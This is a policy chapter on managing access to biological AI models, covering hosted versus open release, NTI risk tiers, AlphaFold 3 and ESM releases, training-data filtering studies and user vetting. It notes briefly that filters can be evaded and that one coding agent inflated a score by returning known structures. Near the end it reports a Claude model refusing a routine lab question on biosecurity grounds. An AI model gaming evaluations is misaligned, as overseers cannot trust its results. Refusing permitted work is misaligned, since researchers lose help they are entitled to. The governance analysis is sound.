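The laboratory in the example project has to decide what users will receive before it can share either version of its genome model. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter from the University of Oxford, gives an early account of the options. Biosecurity groups now usually use the term "managed access" for what Shevlane calls "structured access."

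People who worried about misuse had mostly asked which information about a model to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane pointed out that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can use to get answers without having the file. In 2020, OpenAI let approved users send requests to its language model GPT-3 over the internet without giving them the file. It banned some uses, such as spam, allowed others freely and judged the rest case by case. It could also monitor use, block people who broke the rules and change the rules later.

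Sharing only part of the information works less well, because know-how is harder to divide than facts. A government can reveal how many warheads it has without revealing how to build one. With know-how, Shevlane argues, a user either knows too little to use a technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either got no text or found substitute code online and had full use of the model.

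Shevlane also distinguishes use controls from modification and reproduction controls. Use controls limit who may use a model and for what. They can be part of the software, as when a developer leaves dangerous data out of training, or part of the procedures around it, as when a developer vets users. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from retraining or rebuilding the model without the use controls. A laboratory that filters its training data and then posts the weights has use controls but no modification or reproduction controls to protect them. Researchers have tried to lock downloadable models, for example by encrypting the weights or making them hard to fine-tune, but Shevlane calls control over software on someone else's computer an "uphill struggle".

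### What users get and what the laboratory keeps

A release of code alone shows how a model works and how to train it. Carter and Butchello think this may be enough for a journal to judge what a developer has contributed, but a user still needs data and computing power to get a working model.

With code and training data, a competent user can train a model that performs equally well. Carter and Butchello accept releasing code and data without the weights as a form of managed access where training costs too much for most people. Few biological models meet that condition. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein structure prediction model, would have cost about $10,000 at the cloud prices of the time, which is a small part of a research grant.

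Releasing a model's weights gives users all of its abilities, including any that nobody has tested, and lets them remove built-in safeguards such as watermarks.

| What the laboratory shares | What a user can do | What the laboratory can still see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Study the method, or train a version on other data | Access to its own data and weights |
| Code and training data | Train a close equivalent, with enough skill and computing power | Almost nothing |
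| Code and weights | Run, fine-tune, copy and pass on the model | Breaches of the licence, if it hears of them |
| Hosted access | Send requests and receive results; fine-tune only if the laboratory offers it | Every request, each user's volume of use, and access itself |
| Predictions only | Ask the laboratory to run the model | Every question, before anyone answers it |

The option in the last row is rarer but has worked. In 2020, DeepMind published predicted structures of proteins from the COVID-19 virus without giving biologists a way to run AlphaFold 2. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that runs a detailed epidemic model for federal agencies and explains the results in briefings. This arrangement is secure, but it is slow because each run needs a lot of computing. The team has also found few journals that will publish results from a closed model.

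Even with hosted access, a user who sends enough requests can train an imitation of the model on its answers. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of requests as one defence, but a limit also hinders an honest biologist who wants predictions for ten thousand proteins.

### The NTI release table

Carter and Butchello tie the form of release to the four NTI risk levels.

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights), with limits on further sharing | Hosted access through an API, with oversight |
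|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

At levels 2 to 4, hosting a model reduces the checks on users by one level. Carter and Butchello's reason is that the host keeps control of the model, can see how people use it and can be sure that the built-in safeguards stay in place. For instance, a host can notice an unusual number or pattern of requests, or flag someone who asks a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. A few of the experts they interviewed said that hosting, together with basic checks on users, also makes it harder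 for chatbots and other automated programs to access a tool.

The reduction depends on oversight that mostly doesn't exist yet. Carter and Butchello themselves describe many of the monitoring methods as underdeveloped. A university that puts a level 4 model behind an API but never reads the logs keeps the weights out of reach, which provides some protection but not enough to justify the lighter checks.

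The reduction is also the same for every kind of model, although hosting protects some much better than others. With a general model, the main worry is what somebody might turn it into by further training, and a host can choose not to offer fine-tuning. With a narrow model that predicts how changes affect a dangerous virus, the worry is the output itself, which the host sends to the user. The safety of hosting a narrow model therefore depends on how well the host can refuse dangerous requests, so a funder could reasonably keep the stricter checks for these models until somebody has tested the monitoring.

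Carter and Butchello also vary the licence by level. An ordinary open-source licence, such as the MIT licence, suits level 1. At level 2 the licence should let users share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid sharing. For levels 3 and 4 they suggest a signed agreement instead of a tick box, or a protected computing environment where approved users can work with the weights but cannot download them. Nobody has written standard licences of this kind for biological tools, so each laboratory has to pay its own lawyers or improvise.

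### The example project in the table

The general genome model is at level 2. The laboratory may offer it to anyone through an API, or give the full model to identifiable, legitimate users, which in practice means people who register with an institutional address. It may not post the weights for anonymous download, which most academic laboratories would do by default.

Registration will not stop a determined person, and it may not be worth the trouble for a model that many groups could train on public sequences. But many of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that a simple form reduced risk without much burden. Registration also gives the laboratory a list of people to contact if the model's rating goes up. Someone has to keep the form working after the doctoral student who built it leaves.

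The version trained on virus measurements is at level 4. Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use it may have access through an API. The full model may go only to users with a specific project that requires it, under a licence that forbids sharing. Carter and Butchello would thus allow some copies of even the riskiest weights to leave the laboratory. The security of each copy would depend on another institution, so the laboratory should first ask whether the project could use the hosted version.

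### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2's code was open, but the developers released neither code nor weights for AlphaFold 3. Researchers could use a free web server, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and couldn't handle proteins bound to potential drugs.

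DeepMind's reason for initially limiting AlphaFold 3 to hosted access was mainly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said the company had to balance scientific access against "Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The episode therefore shows how hosted access hinders science, but provides little evidence about how well it prevents misuse.

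Scientists objected within hours. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled colleagues' emails saying "We can’t test them. We can’t reproduce them", in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. Ten researchers then wrote to the journal. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, made three specific complaints:

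- One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had asked repeatedly for the code, but never received it.
- The server's daily limit ruled out large-scale tests, and its refusal of new small molecules meant that nobody could check one of the paper's central claims.
- The published outline of the algorithm would take months to turn into working code, and without access to the original, researchers might not be able to confirm that the copy was right.

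More than 1,000 scientists had signed the open letter to *Nature* about AlphaFold3 by 28 May. *Nature* defended publishing peer-reviewed work from companies as a way to promote sharing, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from ASBMB. DeepMind had by then promised on social media to release the model for academic use within six months, but the article objects that such a post is not binding.

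DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, when it let anyone download the code for non-commercial use and let academics request the weights. According to a message sent to a UCSF (2024) mailing list that day, approval took two to three days. The server's limit rose to 20 predictions a day. The final arrangement resembles the one in the NTI table, with hosted access for everyone and weights for people the developer can identify, although DeepMind adopted it in response to a protest.

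The server gave biologists who could not install the software free use of a leading model from the first day, and it protected Isomorphic's business. But the paper went through review without a proper test, and academic researchers could not build on the model for six months. They also spent effort on replacements, such as the OpenFold group's OpenFold3, an open counterpart that chemists and biologists could inspect and extend, as described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

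Any lead that DeepMind gained was short. In May 2026 the non-profit Biohub released a fully open model, ESMFold2, which it says performs better than AlphaFold 3. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, also quote the computational biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov as saying that other open models have done impressively at predicting how proteins interact. Earlier that year, Isomorphic had announced a stronger model, which it has not released. A laboratory that restricts a model others can rebuild from public data should therefore expect to delay them by perhaps two years, and should decide whether that delay is worth the lost science.

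### ESM3 and the models after it

EvolutionaryScale, founded by former Meta researchers, chose partial release for its protein model ESM3 in June 2024. It posted the code and weights of a small version with 1.4 billion parameters. The largest version, with 98 billion, was available only through an API, and the company planned to give early access first to the most scientifically promising projects, according to the original announcement, *ESM3*, now on the site of its current owner, Biohub.

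For the small version, EvolutionaryScale also removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It filtered the keywords users could enter to request a function. The model was free to download, but its first licence barred commercial use.

OpenAI had already tried releasing a smaller model with GPT-2 in 2019. Shevlane calls size a very imprecise way to control use because small models are worse at everything, not only at dangerous tasks. ESM3 had the same problem. Its success on the hard design tasks that its developer used as tests rose steadily with size, so scientists who downloaded the small version got a weaker research tool. Leaving out virus data is more precise, and it makes little difference to someone designing an enzyme to break down plastic, but it makes the model much less useful for designing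 vaccines.

EvolutionaryScale gained a large group of users for the small model and kept control over the large one. It later moved the small model to the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, while still offering the larger sizes only through its API.

Biohub has since recruited the EvolutionaryScale team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), and the team's releases have become more open. In May 2026 Biohub released the weights of ESMFold2 and of ESMC, the 6-billion-parameter protein model behind it, under the MIT licence. Biohub (2026) argues that open tools let researchers everywhere move faster towards treatments. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that the team tested whether the models would help with specific tasks relevant to misuse, compared them with existing open models and published the evaluations.

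Biohub also runs the models on its own platform, where it blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers whose legitimate work is affected can apply for wider access. The blocks don't apply to the downloadable weights, and Biohub's download page, *ESMFold2*, lists nearly 274,000 downloads in one month, though one user can account for many of them. The filter therefore stops only people who cannot or will not run the model themselves. It also does less harm than the AlphaFold 3 block that delayed mpox researchers, because a virologist can download ESMFold2 instead of waiting for wider access.

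NTI's examples would put ESMC at level 2 or above. It was trained on billions of protein sequences from across all of life, and Biohub has used ESMFold2, which is built on it, to design proteins that worked in the laboratory. Carter and Butchello would want to know who is downloading such a model, and would not use the MIT licence because it lets anyone pass the model on. ESMC's developer, which is careful and has its own safety team, reached a different answer. This doesn't prove the table wrong, but a funder who adopts it should expect grant holders to point out that comparable models are already free to download.

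### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Some developers publish a paper but withhold the code, hoping that this is enough to stop others from rebuilding the tool. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether four AI coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools from published descriptions. On the two simpler tools, the best agents matched or beat the original on the single function tested, at a cost of tens of dollars per attempt. No agent clearly reproduced the hardest tool, and one that scored well had only returned known protein structures. The researchers supplied the training data, which an outsider might not have. The agents may also have remembered published code, and 17 of the 24 attempts at one of the simpler tools showed signs of this.

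Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over what a tool can do. Withholding detail from the paper also helped little. Agents given the full paper did somewhat better on one tool than agents given only the abstract, but showed no consistent gain on the others.

Three tools are too few to show how common this is, and a high score on one measure does not prove that a replica is complete. The results still weaken the case for keeping code secret. In 2024 Wankowicz and colleagues expected that skilled people would need months to reproduce AlphaFold 3 from its published outline. For simpler tools, an agent may now need less than a day. Withholding code delays replication but makes a laboratory's work harder to check, and the delay will probably shrink as agents improve.

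The agents could not have trained anything without the data, so the example laboratory can publish the code for both versions of its model and put its effort into guarding the virus measurements and the level 4 weights.

### The case for openness, and the replies

Moulange and colleagues, who favoured structured access for biological tools in 2023, also called free access to code, data and methods "the engine of modern science". The objections to closing models come from people who use them every day.

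**Peer review.** A reviewer who cannot run a model has to trust the developer's claims about it, as Dunbrack found when DeepMind refused him access. This is the easiest problem to fix, because a journal needs only a few reviewers and the developer can give them full access under a confidentiality agreement. DeepMind could have done this and still limited everyone else to hosted access. Shevlane suggests another method, in which outside researchers write their own test programs and the developer runs them on the model and sends back the results.

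Scientists may need to repeat a result years later. A host can change a model without telling anyone, or shut it down when funding ends, and then nobody can check the published findings. A funder can require the laboratory to keep each published version unchanged and to deposit the weights with a body that would take over if the laboratory stopped hosting the model. Results can then be repeated without making the model public, but outsiders still depend on a service, which is a real loss compared with having their own copy.

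Of the three options, hosted access makes it hardest for other researchers to build on a model. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier open ESM model on surface proteins of the COVID-19 virus and used it to flag all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them, according to Biohub. Meta, which made that model, did not have to foresee or approve the project. Carter and Butchello note that some APIs already offer fine-tuning, but the host then has to judge what each user wants to train on. The BioNTech project would have been a difficult case, because a careful host would want to examine data about which variants spread or escape immunity.

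**Fairness to poorer laboratories.** Wankowicz and colleagues warned that the cost of training models was leaving much of the field to companies. Open weights help because a university can start from a model that someone else paid to train. Carter and Butchello reply that open models are not necessarily accessible. To use downloaded weights, a laboratory needs suitable hardware and someone who can install the software and interpret its output. It needs neither to use a hosted tool with a simple web page. Several of their interviewees cited Galaxy, a free service that runs bioinformatics tools for researchers, as an example of how hosting can widen access.

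The AlphaFold 3 server supports both sides of that argument. It reached people who would never have installed the model, but its limit of ten predictions a day made it useless for anyone who needed thousands. Vetting and distrust of the host can also limit who uses a hosted tool. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that checks on legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South, and that some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. Others might not want to give their names, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts. A funder that wants the benefit Carter and Butchello describe has to pay for enough computing and offer it free to users at home and abroad.

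Critics of managed access say that it concentrates power in the hands of developers, especially those with something to sell. Shevlane answers that open release doesn't distribute power in the sense people usually mean. It lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say in the rules that everyone else follows, and it prevents people from making such rules together. This argument is sound only if somebody other than the developer has a say in the rules, and at AlphaFold 3's launch nobody did until a thousand scientists complained. The problem is easier to solve for publicly funded models, because the funder can write the access rules and hear appeals.

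Most university laboratories have never run a service for outside users, and hosting costs money for years after a grant ends. Shevlane proposed a shared platform that would host models from many laboratories and employ experts to make consistent decisions about access. Four years later, no such platform for risky biological models was in general use. Early in 2026, Yassif wrote for NTI that the organisation would next define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Until such a platform is running, a laboratory with a level 4 model may have to rely on its own university's computing centre.

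### What the example laboratory releases

For the general genome model, the laboratory publishes the code and a list of the public sequences it used. It gives the weights to anyone who registers, under a licence that limits further sharing, and runs a hosted copy for people without the hardware. It should check that any daily cap on the hosted copy is high enough that users don't have to register for the weights.

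For the version trained on virus measurements, the laboratory publishes the code and test results, and offers hosted access to identified users who explain what they need it for. Journal reviewers run their own test cases on the laboratory's machines. The laboratory shares the weights only if a particular project cannot use the service, for example because a public-health laboratory must work on confidential patient samples that it may not send abroad. The laboratory keeps each published version available unchanged so that other scientists can repeat the paper's analyses. It should leave fine-tuning switched off, because a user who trained the model on measurements from a different virus would create a model that no panel had rated.

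## Restricting the training data

The example laboratory can keep its virus-trained model on its own machines, but anyone with the general model and the virus measurements could train something close to it. The measurements therefore need their own access rules, and data may be easier to control than models. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jaspreet Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said that academics rely so heavily on one another's open models that security controls on the models looked "pretty intractable". Restricting a small amount of data would let most models stay open.

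### Scarce data and public money

Genetic sequences are abundant. One public archive holds more than 50 petabytes of raw sequence data, according to the National Academies committee, and biologists don't know what much of it does. Functional data, which are measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, are scarce because specialists have to produce them in a laboratory. Pannu guesses that at most dozens of laboratories produce the kinds that would need the strictest controls.

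Public funders pay for some of this work, but nobody has counted how much. Pannu says that no system tracks such datasets and that private work is harder to see than government-funded work. Steph Guerra led an August 2026 RAND study of AI-enabled bioweapons. She said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that drug companies already restrict most of their data, and that open data from universities and research institutes concerned her more. A public funder can set terms for much of that open data before anyone collects it.

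US law leaves room for such terms. Judd (2026) points out in a policy memo that the federal programme for dangerous pathogens controls who may possess them but does not restrict access to their genetic sequences, many of which are already public.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on some biological data after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. In a February 2026 paper in *Science*, Doni Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, sets out the details. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

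| Level | Data, in general terms | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access | Access logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range and survival outside the body, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity | Security keys and hidden markers that help trace leaks |
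| 3 | Measurements of spread, severity, immune evasion or resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a stated purpose | Data stay in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Measurements of variants that are more dangerous than natural forms, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening first | As level 3, with stricter identity checks |

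At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to the data, run it on protected computers and take away only results that pass a check. England's OpenSAFELY already gives researchers this kind of access to health records. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights can retain much of the information in the data.

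Some of the proposed safeguards are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hiding sensitive data throughout a research process may be "very difficult or impossible", and that AI training would need far more computing power than existing health platforms offer. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

The scheme would apply only to new data. Lead researchers would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple official tool, and a trained institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers could appeal a classification to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included deadlines and appeals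 because NIH's committees for human genetic data can take months and leave applicants with almost no way to challenge a refusal.

Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0, but that share is a poor guide to how many scientists the rules would affect. Level 1 covers new sequences of every virus that infects an animal or a plant, so it would include routine disease surveillance. Its requirements, an account and a download log, are a light burden, but they would apply to thousands of virologists.

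The definitions of levels 1 to 4 also rely on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model, although Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate". Government auditors made a similar complaint about the 2017 framework. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the Board to replace the wording in the level definitions with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two committees could put the same dataset at different levels.

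### Evo 2's exclusions

Without official rules, some developers have restricted their own training data. The Arc Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained Evo 2 on more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from over 128,000 genomes. The team left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), but kept viruses that infect bacteria. It then released the weights, code and training data.

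Pannu, who worked on the exclusions, says Evo 2 performed roughly at chance on tests involving the excluded viruses. The team did not train an unfiltered version, so nobody knows how well one would have done. EvolutionaryScale compared filtered and unfiltered versions of its protein model ESM3, and the filtered version was worse at predicting how viral proteins work.

Developers who voluntarily filter training data have to guess what to exclude, as Pannu pointed out in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). For an open model, filtering also works best when somebody controls access to the excluded data.

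### How much filtering removes

The most careful test so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the widely used ESM-2. Some models were trained on all the data, and others on data that excluded proteins from human-infecting viruses, from all viruses, or from groups of intermediate breadth.

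The team then gave the models three kinds of test:

- **Filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence.** Filtered models did worse on viral proteins at every size.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The team compared predictions with laboratory measurements. Filtering made a statistically clear difference only in the two largest models. In the largest, the average correlation with the viral measurements fell by 0.124.
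- **Predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.** Accuracy on viral proteins fell in models of 150 million parameters and above, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest.

Performance on other proteins barely changed on the first two tests and rose slightly on the third in the two largest models.

Removing viral data had a larger effect on larger models because they learn more from whatever data they have. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version but only 0.071 for the version trained without viruses. Their gains on non-viral proteins were almost identical.

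A single virus family accounted for most of the average loss on the first two tests, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used one design and stopped training earlier than ESM-2's developers had. They scored the models' skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how a change in those scores relates to the risk of harm.

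Filtering the training data was not a durable safeguard on its own, because people with a model's weights and the missing data can restore most of the lost capability.

In 2025, the National Academies committee thought developers could not pick out particular data points whose removal would block risky predictions but keep related useful ones. That left excluding "large swaths" of data as the main option, which the committee considered impractical. In one of the larger models, Maiwald and colleagues removed just 0.11% of the training proteins, those from human-infecting viruses. Removing 42 times as many increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times. So removing a small share of the data can still have an effect. But the committee was right that filtering removes useful abilities, such as help with vaccine design, along with the risky ones.

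The filtering study supports the data levels in one respect. Models mostly lost ability on the virus families that the team had removed from the training data, and they did not make up for the loss by learning from other families. This suggests that controlling one family's data could limit what models learn about that family.

Removing sequences, which are level 1 data, did not test the levels' main assumption that functional measurements matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses multiply, and say they would have to revise the scheme if sequences turned out to be enough. That would be awkward because level 1 has the lightest controls and most existing sequences are already public.

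### Outbreaks

Scientists need to share data quickly when a new disease appears. In *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, and suggest that expert panels could grant the exception.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia considers how this system would have worked in early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine developers chose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of the measurements from this work might have been at level 3 or 4. A panel would have had to open them before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and possibly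 before its members could meet.

Access to the first genome would probably have been less of a problem, since level 1 requires little more than an account. The exception's larger gap is in older data. Pannu notes that vaccine designers knew which protein to target because of years of research on the earlier SARS virus. If the exception covers only the pathogen causing the outbreak, measurements of its relatives stay restricted, and those may be the most useful data in the first week. A funder should include close relatives in the exception and name an official who can apply it within a day.

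### Data already public

Pannu accepts that nobody can remove existing data from the internet and says trying is "probably not worth the effort". She argues for controls because of the data still to be produced. The White House's Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on large scientific datasets, and Biohub's investments are likely to produce far more systematic measurements than biologists have now. If some of those measurements concern pandemic viruses, she wants their owners to know who downloads them.

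This is a reasonable answer for functional data, where the largest collections may not exist yet. It is weaker for protein sequences, because most of the relevant ones are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues say. New rules would not stop models from learning abilities from old data, and a restriction becomes less useful as similar datasets appear elsewhere. The Board would therefore need to lower a dataset's level when its contents are no longer scarce.

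### Other countries

Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise researchers could move the work abroad, and one open database anywhere would make the data available worldwide. They argue that no country benefits when the ability to design dangerous viruses spreads. Pannu adds that a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a government, which would struggle to protect its own people, so China has as much reason as the United States to control the data.

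Governments that agree on the danger may still disagree about who should hold the data. The better argument for starting early is that the United States produces most of the data that would fall into the high levels, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). American rules could therefore cover much of the problem before any treaty. US funding conditions can also apply to foreign laboratories, as they could have to Fouchier's team in Rotterdam, whose bird flu work NIH had funded. But the July 2026 policy limits federal money for some foreign research, which will reduce US influence over that work.

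### The example project's two datasets

The general genome model learns from sequences that are already public, so the data levels do not apply to it. The laboratory should probably still leave out viruses that infect people and animals, as the Evo 2 team did. If genome models behave like the protein models in the filtering study, most biologists studying what human or plant DNA does would lose little. The gain is also limited because registered users will hold the weights, so a filter would mainly stop people from getting virus predictions without further work.

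Filtering the general model's training data makes the second version harder to build, because that version would start with little information on the virus it is meant to make predictions about. The laboratory would have to add back sequences from related viruses during fine-tuning, inside the secure environment.

The virus measurements are new and fall at level 3 or 4. They belong at level 4 if the virus is from a family that could cause a human pandemic and the experiments identify changes that make it spread more easily or evade immunity better than natural forms. The lead researcher would make that judgement before the experiments begin, without knowing the results. An appeal is likely if early results show no such changes, and the committee should agree in advance to review the level at that point.

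Either level would rule out the laboratory's planned public deposit of the measurements. That would protect the general model's level 2 rating, because nobody could download the data it lacks. Either level would also tighten the release terms for the virus-trained version. The NTI scheme lets some users have a level 4 model's weights for a specific project, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would keep weights trained on high-hazard data inside the secure environment. Under the stricter rule, a public-health laboratory with confidential patient samples could not have its own copy, so the funder would have to decide which rule takes priority before promising anyone the weights.

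If the virus starts an outbreak, the exception would let the laboratory publish the measurements, but the laboratory could not withdraw them afterwards. It should first give identified researchers immediate access to the measurements in the secure environment, and publish them openly only if that proves too slow.

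## Checking users and monitoring use

The release plan for the example project requires someone to decide who counts as an identifiable, legitimate user and who has a good enough reason to query the virus-trained model. Carter and Butchello list possible checks for each step of the NTI scheme. They borrowed many from companies that make DNA to order, which have had to vet their customers, and they expect developers to adapt the list.

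### What the NTI checks ask of applicants

Anyone may use a level 1 tool without a check. To confirm that someone is an "identifiable, legitimate user", the developer automatically checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with an interest in biology. The usual evidence is an institutional email address, but membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation is also acceptable. If the developer has never heard of the institution, checking its website may be enough.

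When users must also have a reason to access the tool, the developer checks their identity more closely, such as by video call or with a government-issued document. The developer then checks that the person belongs to the scientific community, using publications, conference talks or an ORCID record (a permanent identifier for researchers). For a company, a relevant public mission can be enough. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the user should have completed it.

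In the strictest check, the user documents a specific project that needs the tool. The developer reads the grant papers or evidence of institutional oversight and contacts someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

Three invented applicants would meet these checks quite differently.

| Check | Doctoral student at a large university | Four-person biotechnology company | Virologist at a little-known institute |
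|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, legitimate user | Passes within minutes on a university email address | Passes if it has a website | May have only a personal email address and have to explain the affiliation |
| Plus a reason | Has few publications, so depends on a supervisor's word | Has to describe work it would rather keep secret | Passes a video call, but the reviewer may not know the journals |
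| Plus a specific project | Shows the supervisor's grant | Has no grant, so shows a contract or investor papers | May have no formal oversight committee to vouch for the work |

Verifying the head of the laboratory, who then answers for its members, easily solves the student's problem. The virologist's is harder because an overworked reviewer will tend to trust familiar names. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person, not software, to judge what applicants submit. The list offers alternatives at most steps, so a missing ORCID record need not disqualify an applicant. But an honest virologist might still struggle with half the items, and the list may not keep out a well-run front organisation, which could satisfy all of them.

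When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, DNA suppliers often ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. The NTI scheme does not require this even at level 4, because a model supplies only information. Requiring a biosafety officer's signature for the virus-trained model would still add little work, since most users who want its predictions for laboratory work already have such an officer.

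### What older access systems have run into

Biologists already apply for access to several kinds of sensitive data. NIH's dbGaP database holds genetic and health records from many studies. An official at the researcher's institution signs the application, and an NIH committee checks that the proposed use fits what the participants agreed to. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, has an access committee that decides whether applicants are "bona fide researchers".

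These systems protect the privacy of the people in the data, so their record is of little use for judging whether access checks stop weapons work, but it does show how long checks can take. NIH's genetic-data committees can take months, whereas academics who asked for AlphaFold 3's weights waited only a few days. DeepMind mostly had to check that an applicant was an academic, while the NIH committees have to judge the proposed research.

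GISAID, the database through which laboratories share influenza and COVID-19 virus sequences, checks new users lightly. They register with an institutional email address and accept terms that mainly protect the laboratories that contribute data and want credit for it. Its best-known dispute involved users it had already admitted. In March 2023 GISAID suspended the accounts of an international group of scientists who had analysed Chinese sequences from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its terms, and the scientists denied it. GISAID both made the accusation and decided the case, at a time when the origin of the pandemic was in dispute.

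Customer checks by DNA suppliers are changing from good practice to an obligation. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises institutions to work out how the new federal rules will affect them before the purchasing deadlines.

A funder that wants to copy any of these systems should first ask its operator for the number of applications, the refusal rate, the typical wait and the number of confirmed breaches. The refusal rate is the least informative, because a rate near zero might mean either that unsuitable people never apply or that the reviewers approve everyone.

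### Checking people instead of filtering content

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for biological tools. It borrows from the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to identify their customers and monitor their transactions for signs of crime.

The case for checking users and monitoring use starts from the weaknesses of content filters. Users can get around keyword filters. Comparison with known pathogens misses designs that don't resemble them, and software cannot yet reliably predict whether a new protein would be harmful. A host that relies on filters therefore has to block a lot of legitimate work or let some dangerous work through. It can more easily check who a user is and whether their requests fit the work they described.

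In this scheme, a researcher applies through an employer, which confirms the person's identity and vouches for the project. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts, with stricter conditions for riskier models. The host refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws. A researcher without an employer needs an institution as a sponsor.

The host then screens the model's outputs and reviews any that match a pathogen, without treating the match as proof of wrongdoing. If a user who develops influenza vaccines generates something resembling a viral protein, a reviewer checks the stated purpose and lets the work continue. The same output from a user who claimed to study mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) would lead to a closer review. The host also watches for patterns that develop over months, and a person must review the case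 before anyone loses access.

Working biologists have many complaints about filters. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher putting one routine question, about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, to two Claude models and four leading open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the others all answered. An expert colleague gave the two best answers, both from open-weight models, 85%, and one of them cost five cents. A single question can't establish how often models refuse, but in this case the refusal affected only a user who wouldn't switch models.

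Developers can also improve their filters over time. Anthropic first gave its Claude Fable 5 model a very broad biology filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with outside experts to exempt harmless uses, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

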